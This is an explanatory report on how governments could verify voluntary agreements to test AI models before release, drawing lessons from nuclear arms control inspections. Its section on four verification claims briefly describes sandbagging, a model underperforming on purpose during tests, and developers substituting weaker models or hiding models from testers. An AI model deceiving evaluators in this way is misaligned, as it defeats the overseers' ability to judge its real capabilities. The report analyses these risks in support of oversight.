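# Verifying Voluntary Agreements That Give Governments Access to AI Models Before Release

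## What do the agreements promise, and what would have to be checked?

In a pre-deployment access agreement, a company that trains artificial intelligence models (the developer) voluntarily lets a government body test a model before its release. Officials in the United States and Britain want to learn before the public does whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. The main testing body in the United States has been the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Because participation is voluntary, the value of an agreement depends on whether the developer does what it agreed to do and whether the government could tell if it did not.

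### The thing under test

A model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a user's text into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Training runs for weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints saved a few days apart may behave almost identically, or quite differently if the model was trained on a new skill in between, and the company may use the same name for both.

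What users get from a model depends on its configuration, which consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), the filters that screen questions and answers, tools such as a web browser, the software that routes each question to one of several models, and the computing budget that limits how long the model works on it. A developer can change what the public receives by altering any other part of the configuration while leaving the weights the same.

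Some parts of the configuration are safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful work. A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by training the model to refuse, or add one outside the weights by putting a filter around the model. Both kinds interfere with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. For example, a tester might supply software with a known flaw and see whether the model produces a working attack. If the model refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have produced one. Testers therefore prefer a version with the safeguards off, and they put effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do.

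The simplest way to identify which weights somebody tested is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and cryptographers designed the method so that nobody should be able to construct a second file that matches the first. A tester and a developer can compare fingerprints months apart without sharing the files. But they learn only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ, and harmlessly storing the same weights in another format changes the hash as completely as swapping in different weights would.

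### The American agreements

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were the first companies to sign agreements. On 29 August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as setting up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

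Access after release is important for verification because, if officials could test only beforehand, they would have no agreed way to examine what the public then received. The announcement does not define "major", which leaves room for argument about what the word covers.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The 2024 description therefore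 shows how those two agreements started, but it may be a poor guide to what they now require.

The May announcement gives more detail about practice. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

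That last figure shows that developers do hand models over, including some the public has never seen. It does not show what share of the developers' models was evaluated before release, because the 40 evaluations include work done after release, several may concern one model, and NIST did not report alongside them how many models the developers had built. The word "frequently" is also too vague to show how often CAISI had to work around safeguards that a developer had kept in place.

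CAISI's standing has since become less certain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A small staff in the middle of a reorganisation can do less to check whether an agreement is being kept.

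### AISI's access in Britain

NIST's two announcements summarise the American memoranda in a few sentences without reproducing them. The British government has published its own memoranda. One of them, the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, commits the two sides to collaborate on understanding capabilities and security risks. Their collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The parties describe the document as voluntary and not legally binding.

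The UK government's December 2025 *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* uses firmer language. It provides for enhanced sharing of technical information and priority technical access to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Alongside it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a separate research memorandum with the company, covering shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two had already worked together for two years, including on testing frontier models.

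Something similar holds for the other two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary, Whittaker writes that the two companies reported in October 2025 on voluntary work with both AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen safeguards. A month earlier, AISI had written that developers provided "deep system access".

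The published wording of the OpenAI memorandum gives an outsider little to verify. The company promises to collaborate in ways that may include a new information-sharing programme, so it could withhold a particular model without breaking its promise. In practice, it has done more than the text requires, but an inspector can hold a party only to what the text says.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added to these arrangements on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers access to models, gave three officials 60 days to carry out two tasks. The officials are the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the director of the Cybersecurity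 and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, although four weeks earlier it had described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing.

One task was to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, with the agencies keeping the final decision.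 The benchmark also covers only cyber skills, so a model with exceptional knowledge of dangerous biology but ordinary hacking skill would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early. The president listed the subjects of the conditions on access (confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, protection of intellectual property, use and nondisclosure) but did not write the conditions themselves.

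The order provides for "up to" 30 days of access, so a developer that gave testers only three days would still meet its terms. The period comes before the planned release to the other trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe it as coming before the public launch. If weeks pass between those two releases, the developer can keep changing the model after the government's access period has ended.

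Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Under a clause near the end of the order, the order creates no right that any party can enforce in court against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked from a government laboratory would have to seek a remedy outside the order.

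### A framework few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily for everyone. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that attended a briefing that day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

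Outsiders know the contents only through unnamed people who attended such meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they described a framework that applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither criterion is clearly defined. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, rather than a single agency. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This is the most useful detail in the account for anyone worried that the tested model may differ from the released one, but it is apparently a request rather than a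 requirement.

The White House let nobody scan or photograph the final document, so participants have no copy and companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One person summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". It was also unsettled who in government reviews the models and how a developer should start the process. Two honest parties could therefore disagree about whether one of them had broken a term, and neither could consult the text to settle it.

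Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

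Conner also calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and events earlier in the summer partly support this description. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, in Forlini's account, effectively took both off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

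Developers thus have reasons to cooperate that the agreements don't mention. This pressure probably makes open refusal rarer. It may also make quiet evasion more tempting, because a developer that fears a blocked launch benefits if its model looks weaker in testing than it is.

### Who tests first

Under a 2024 memorandum, the American and British institutes were to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*). The partnership came under strain twice in September 2026.

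Early in the month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, expected more decisions like it. McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Others saw the decision as a loss for safety as well as for Britain.

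On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that a senior official justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy predated the dispute, and it is hard to reconcile with the access that AISI had until then. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

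The request seems to have lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters got no immediate response from the companies or the president's representatives (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Conner's question about foreign governments was still unresolved two days later, so the reversal may have changed the practice without changing the framework behind it.

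A government can tell when a developer has refused it access to a model, as AISI could when it did not receive one. Verification is for the harder case, in which the developer grants access and the government wants to know how useful that access was.

### Four claims

Verifying an agreement means checking what the developer did, which is separate from evaluating whether its model is safe. A developer could hand over the right model and hide nothing, and so keep its agreement, even if testers then find that the model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. Another developer could break its agreement by substituting a weaker model, even if the original would have harmed nobody. Evaluation still depends on verification, because a safety finding applies to the model the testers actually had.

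"The agreement was kept" is itself too coarse to check. It contains at least four claims, and each would need its own evidence.

*The model tested is the model released.* Developers revise models up to launch and afterward, so this claim applies only as of a particular date. CAISI's practice of testing models without some of their safeguards also makes the claim harder to check. If the safeguards are filters outside the weights, testers and users can have identical weights, and matching hashes would show this. If the developer instead produces a version without trained refusals, its weights and hashes will differ from the released model's, just as they would if the developer had sent a different model entirely. The government then needs a record of how the two versions are related, which comparing hashes can't provide.

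*The testers saw the model's full abilities.* A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers failed to draw out its abilities, or that it is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability, whether through its own behaviour or because its developer designed it to. Proving that the testers had the right weights does not show which explanation is correct. The same weights can look far less capable in a test with a small computing budget and no tools than they will when customers use them.

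The known terms give little support to the claim that a developer hid no other model from the government. In 2024 the promise covered "major new models". Under the executive order, the developer decides whether to submit a model for a determination, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. A powerful model that a company used only internally might therefore never trigger the 30-day period. Some developers have shown CAISI unreleased models, but nobody can tell whether any are missing without a full list of the models that exist.

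*Testing did not expose the developer's secrets.* The government makes this promise, and the developer wants proof that nobody copied the weights and that no test result reached a competitor. The reported storage rules and access logs address this, although the government would be keeping the logs on itself. Every additional agency that joins an evaluation adds people who could leak. Checking the other three claims also makes this promise harder to keep, because a government that wants to confirm a model's identity, draw out its abilities or search for undeclared ones will ask for deeper access, which puts more of the developer's secrets within reach.

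The administration has not publicly offered a method for any of this. According to ABC News, it also has not said how it will monitor the separate voluntary safety pact that Trump asked leading companies to join in September.

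## How did arms control inspectors check that promises were kept?

American and Soviet arms inspectors had to find out whether a rival was keeping its promises about weapons it would not let them examine freely. A government that has to take a developer's word about its models has much the same problem. Over several decades, the two sides and the international inspectors who watch civilian nuclear plants settled on a sequence of steps. Each party declares what it has and marks the items so that inspectors can recognise them. The inspectors examine a sample, keep watch between visits, and ask for an explanation when the evidence doesn't match the declaration.

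### From declaration to dispute

A declaration is a party's own statement of what it holds or does. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that even a false declaration is useful, because it commits the liar to details. Inspectors would need to know about many of a country's bases to disprove a national total of missiles, but if the country lists the number at each base, a visit to one base can expose the lie. Dishonest parties also contradict themselves. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants worldwide, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents described it as material for acid filtration. The agency concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely a secret reactor.

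Marking the items stops the host from showing inspectors the same one twice or swapping in a substitute. Missiles and nuclear fuel assemblies carry serial numbers, and the IAEA's seals have features that are hard to counterfeit. Inspectors arrive at short notice and pick items at random, so the host never knows which ones it could safely tamper with. Most of the inspection is simple counting, weighing and measuring with a tape.

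Between visits, the IAEA leaves cameras running and containers sealed. If a seal is whole and the recording shows that nobody touched the container, the last measurement is still valid. This is a chain of custody, an unbroken record that the item present now is the one examined earlier. Missiles move, so countries do much of the monitoring by satellite, and several treaties forbid either side to jam the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

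The parties to an agreement need somewhere to raise discrepancies. The United States and Russia used joint commissions. The IAEA can ask a country for more information, repeat a measurement or request extra access. In principle, it can report a country to the UN Security Council because it can't verify a declaration, without proving that the country is building a bomb. In practice, Baker finds that the agency has kept such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

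### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because even one missile in the wrong place is a violation. This ban was also easier to check because armies need flight tests to keep such missiles reliable, and the other side can track those tests by radar.

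The plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, made verification harder because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so a banned SS-20 could be hidden inside what looked like a permitted missile (The Moscow Times, 2012). An inspector could not tell from outside which one was in the railcar.

The Americans therefore stationed monitors outside such plants. Baker describes teams of 30 who lived next door and never went inside. They watched a fence fitted with sensors, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, with advance notice. The monitors measured whatever came out, and if measuring couldn't settle the question, they could X-ray it. Soviet monitors did the same job at a plant in Magna, Utah.

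The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, caused the worst quarrel of the treaty's early years. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Soviet railcars carrying missiles passed through the beam while American inspectors judged from the image whether the missile inside was banned. The two governments did not agree on the equipment and procedures until December 1989, a year and a half after the treaty took effect. In March 1990 they disagreed over whether the machine was ready, and a missile left the plant with the dispute unresolved, an episode that Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point. Negotiators then agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet objections without reducing what the machine could do under the agreement, and it was scanning railcars by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

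The dispute over the inspectors' equipment was enough to stop the checks, whether or not either side suspected the other of hiding an SS-20 missile. Anyone who signs an agreement before settling the testing procedure should expect a similar dispute.

The treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, as its text provided, well before the dispute that ended the treaty itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* reports that American officials had concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013. They accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mainly by satellites and other remote sensors, was adequate. That seems fair because the Americans did find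 the missile, though the public record leaves unclear how long it took them.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011, set ceilings instead of a ban, so inspectors now had to count weapons that the other side was allowed to keep. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

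The two sides exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and updated it twice a year. Between updates, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage. The U.S. State Department (2010) explained when the treaty was signed that every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, which was included in the notifications and which inspectors could check on site. An inspector who found a missile at a new base could look through the notifications to see how it had got there.

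New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten of them, known as Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were at sites that held only non-deployed ones. The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported New START, argued that the drop was only apparent. It said that one Type One inspection covered as much as two START I inspections, making the total equivalent to 28, and that there were 35 sites to inspect in Russia, compared with 70 across four countries under START I.

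The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes a Type One inspection at a missile base. The host first declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead, were on every deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile. The host opened its front end, keeping the cones covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them. They did not establish that each cone held a real warhead, which is much harder to show without revealing the design. The check worked mainly because the host had to declare a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

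Inspecting ten missiles a year from an arsenal of hundreds would probably miss a small violation but almost certainly catch a large one. If a fraction f of the missiles carry more warheads than declared and inspectors pick at random, the chance that n inspections find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 5 percent of the missiles are overloaded, ten inspections have about a 40 percent chance of finding one, and five years of inspections have about a 92 percent chance. When 30 percent are overloaded, the chance is 97 percent in a single year.

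New START had no permanent monitors at Votkinsk. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* attributes the change to the Bush administration, which had agreed to end the monitoring, and to Russia, which refused to restore it. Baker, drawing on the treaty's chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, gives another reason, which is that the monitoring was expensive and not very useful. Notice and serial numbers could replace monitors at the gate partly because the Americans now only had to count missiles, not distinguish banned ones from permitted ones.

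New START's verification system broke down in stages. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections during the Covid pandemic, and Russia rejected American attempts to restart them in the second half of 2022. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections.

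New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no successor is under negotiation, although the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks.

### How much checking is enough?

American officials worked to a standard of "effective" verification associated with Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised President Reagan. Nitze told the Senate in 1988, as it considered whether to approve the INF Treaty, that if the other side broke the limits in a way that mattered militarily, the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond and so deny the other side any benefit from cheating. Inspectors were not expected to guarantee that Russia had exactly 1,550 warheads on its missiles, and could not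 have done so.

Requiring certainty would have made agreements harder to negotiate. To be sure that no forbidden missile existed anywhere in the Soviet Union, inspectors would have needed unrestricted access to the whole country, and the Soviet government would then have wanted the same access to the United States. Under Nitze's standard, negotiators could instead ask how big a violation would have to be before it did harm, and how long the harm would take.

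The State Department's report on 2024, the year after inspections and data had both stopped, uses much the same reasoning. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone above the limits on a large scale. It thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not certify that Russia had complied, but it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security. The department acknowledged that even inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number. Without inspections, the Americans lost the finer detail, but satellites and spying were still enough to rule out the violations that would have mattered most.

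The IAEA puts numbers on the same idea. It tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a country needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90 percent chance of catching a diversion. Baker cites critics who think the quantities are too large, by a factor of perhaps two to eight, and that modern centrifuges have made the intervals too long. If the critics are right, inspectors could meet their targets and still miss the diversion of enough material for a bomb.

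For an access agreement, a significant violation would be something like releasing a model with much stronger hacking skills than the one the government tested. A change in how politely the model writes would not count. There would be less time to catch a violation than in nuclear arms control. A country that wants to shift the nuclear balance has to load warheads onto many missiles, which takes time and leaves traces, whereas a released model can reach millions of people on its first day. If somebody finds a substitution a week later, the developer can still withdraw or restrict the model, but only if it has not published the weights.

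### Promises that nobody had to make

INF and New START were binding treaties. The AI agreements are voluntary, and nuclear history has closer parallels for those.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), but all five have signed voluntary offer agreements with the agency. Under these agreements, the state lists the civilian facilities that are eligible for inspection, the agency chooses which of them to inspect, and the state can later withdraw a facility or its material. The agency has inspected only a few of the eligible facilities, because it has little reason to spend its budget checking for secret weapons production in states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

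The nuclear-weapon states offered to accept inspectors in their own commercial plants to ease other countries' fear that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, not to constrain their own arsenals. Baker reports that this willingness was critical in easing that fear. The offers served their purpose, but they provide little evidence about a state's nuclear activities as a whole. The agency can conclude only that the material it selected stayed in peaceful use, or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows. Similarly, a government that tests only the models a developer chooses to submit can draw no conclusion about the developer's other models.

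The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives went further with even less checking. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. There was no treaty and no inspections. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Bush wanted its tactical weapons under secure control sooner than a treaty could be negotiated. START I, signed that July, had taken nine years to conclude.

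The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service in a few years, including kinds that no treaty had limited. Nobody outside Russia can say how completely Russia did its part. American officials later complained that it had not eliminated all the warheads it had promised to, and Russian officials rejected the complaint. American estimates of the short-range warheads Russia still has have run from about 1,000 to 2,000, and the range is that wide because there are no declarations to check. The argument was still going on in February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that an American under-secretary of state that month called Russia's lead in such weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

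In September 2025 Russia made another promise of this type, offering to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended, "without verification", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but neither country now has inspectors to check whether the other is complying.

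Unverified promises seem to hold best when the parties making them already want to do what they promised. A 2002 treaty limiting warhead numbers had no verification provisions of its own, and American intelligence agencies admitted that they could not confidently verify it once START I's inspections lapsed. They still expected Russia to comply, because keeping a larger arsenal was expensive. Similarly, a developer that wants the government's help finding security flaws will probably hand over the right model even if nobody checks. It is less likely to do so if an honest test could stop it from launching the model.

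### How much of this carries over to AI?

Baker's study makes the most detailed case that much of arms control verification carries over to AI. Baker wrote it mainly as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, and it concerns treaties between states on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Verification would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, such as an activity log that shows any tampering. Baker expects three main obstacles: fear of exposing secrets, cost, and a lack of precedents and legal powers. Baker argues that enough preparation would reduce each one to a level that a successful nuclear verification system has already handled.

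Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand close to the missiles. Baker's rough calculations put the cost of inspecting data centres at or below what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, fifteen times the yearly allocation of the American testing centre, though the agency covers most of the world. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weak one. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's declared plants, and the superpowers tried inspections on medium-range missiles before allowing them for the long-range missiles they cared about most.

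This argument depends heavily on the preparations. Somebody would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a first, incomplete inspection system that could be expanded later. Baker also grants that governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, and that in 2023 they were likely less willing to pay for AI verification.

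Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each type, covering the spread of weapons, the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. But few countries are known to have tried to cheat under those systems, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record. Weaker systems did fail, most famously in Iraq, where a secret weapons programme grew up in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Strengthening the rules afterwards took years, partly because each country had to ratify the changes. An agency and a company could strengthen an AI access agreement faster, since they can rewrite a memorandum in weeks, but they could weaken it just as quickly.

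*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 IAEA verification tools. For each, Krawec looks for an AI counterpart and assesses how hard it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could exist. Krawec examines three counterparts in detail. A public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records about AI, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use, rates high for feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Extra voluntary reporting by developers, such as incident reports and adversarial testing results, rates medium. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

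The ranking measures how easily someone could set up each tool, not how much it would verify. The easiest tool could catch a developer contradicting its own public statements, but it could not show which weights the government had tested. The hardest is the closest to a real declaration, but even that would list chips, not models. Krawec's finding about the IAEA's method may be more useful for access agreements. The agency compares what a country reports with what IAEA inspectors measure and what outsiders publish, so a false report has to match both to go undetected.

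Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", but notes that critics often dismiss the idea because of differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. Some of these differences matter a great deal for access agreements, and others matter less than they seem to.

The most obvious difference between missiles and model weights is that weights can be copied. A missile is in one place at a time, so inspectors can count missiles and notice when one is gone. Weights can be copied with almost no effort, and the original stays where it was. A serial number inside the file would be copied too. Inspectors therefore can't rely on counting copies, and a developer worried about theft from a government laboratory can't check for it by looking for something missing. Copying is less of a problem for checking whether two models are the same, because any exact copy can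 be used for the comparison. Baker adds that enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

Models also change faster than missiles. New START's twice-yearly updates suited weapons that stay in service for decades, but a developer may alter a model or its filters every week, so a test result can be out of date before the testers have written it up. Notifications of each change would be a better practice to copy than periodic inspections, provided the two sides agree on which changes to report. Without such a rule, the government would get either too many trivial notices or none.

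Under New START, each side inspected the other, so each could withhold cooperation if the other stopped cooperating, as the United States did in 2023. A company that gives a government access to its models has no right to inspect the government in return. The government has other means of pressure, such as contracts and export controls, and it can pass laws that bind the company, which the United States could not do to the Soviet Union. But the government may also be a customer that wants the model soon, or a sponsor that wants its own country's company to win, which gives other countries reason to doubt its report that a model passed inspection. Other countries take the IAEA's findings seriously partly because the agency doesn't belong to the country it inspects.

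Secrecy may be the hardest difference to get around. Nuclear inspectors needed very little secret information. They could count cones under a cover without learning how the cones were built. Baker leaves open whether AI inspectors could manage with so little. To learn what a model can do, a tester has to run it, often with its safeguards off, which means using the thing the developer wants to protect.

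## How did inspectors confirm a secret object without seeing inside it?

New START inspectors counted the cones on a missile without finding out whether each one held a real warhead. They could accept this because the treaty limited only the warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, and a country has little reason to arm its missiles with dummies. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement, inspectors would see only closed containers. The host could fill some with scrap, destroy the scrap in front of the inspectors and keep the weapons.

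An inspector has to know that the object in the container is a warhead, but the host must keep the warhead's design secret, partly for legal reasons. Mayhew (2021) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries acquire such weapons, even indirectly, and a warhead's design would help a great deal. Ordinary instruments don't solve the problem, because raw measurements good enough to identify a warhead can also reveal how it is made.

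### Attributes and templates

The attribute check is one of two methods that weapons laboratories have developed. The two sides agree on properties that a warhead must have, and the inspector learns only whether the object has them. A Russian-built system called AVNG checked whether the object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether it was weapons-grade, meaning it had less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. Inspectors can test such an instrument beforehand on unclassified plutonium, and nobody has to store secret data between inspections.

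Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have fixed the thresholds for an attribute check, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, a host could remove almost 2 kilograms from a 4-kilogram component and still pass. An attribute check also can't tell one type of warhead from another.

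In a template check, the inspector compares the object with a reference item, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. An instrument records a fingerprint of each, usually from the gamma rays they give off, and checks whether they match. One American system, described in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), uses a fingerprint of only 16 numbers, one for each band of radiation energy. It grew out of equipment that workers at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas have used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers.

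Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. But the stored fingerprint is itself secret, so someone has to guard it. The method also depends on the reference item being genuine, because if it is a fake, the inspector will accept every copy of the fake.

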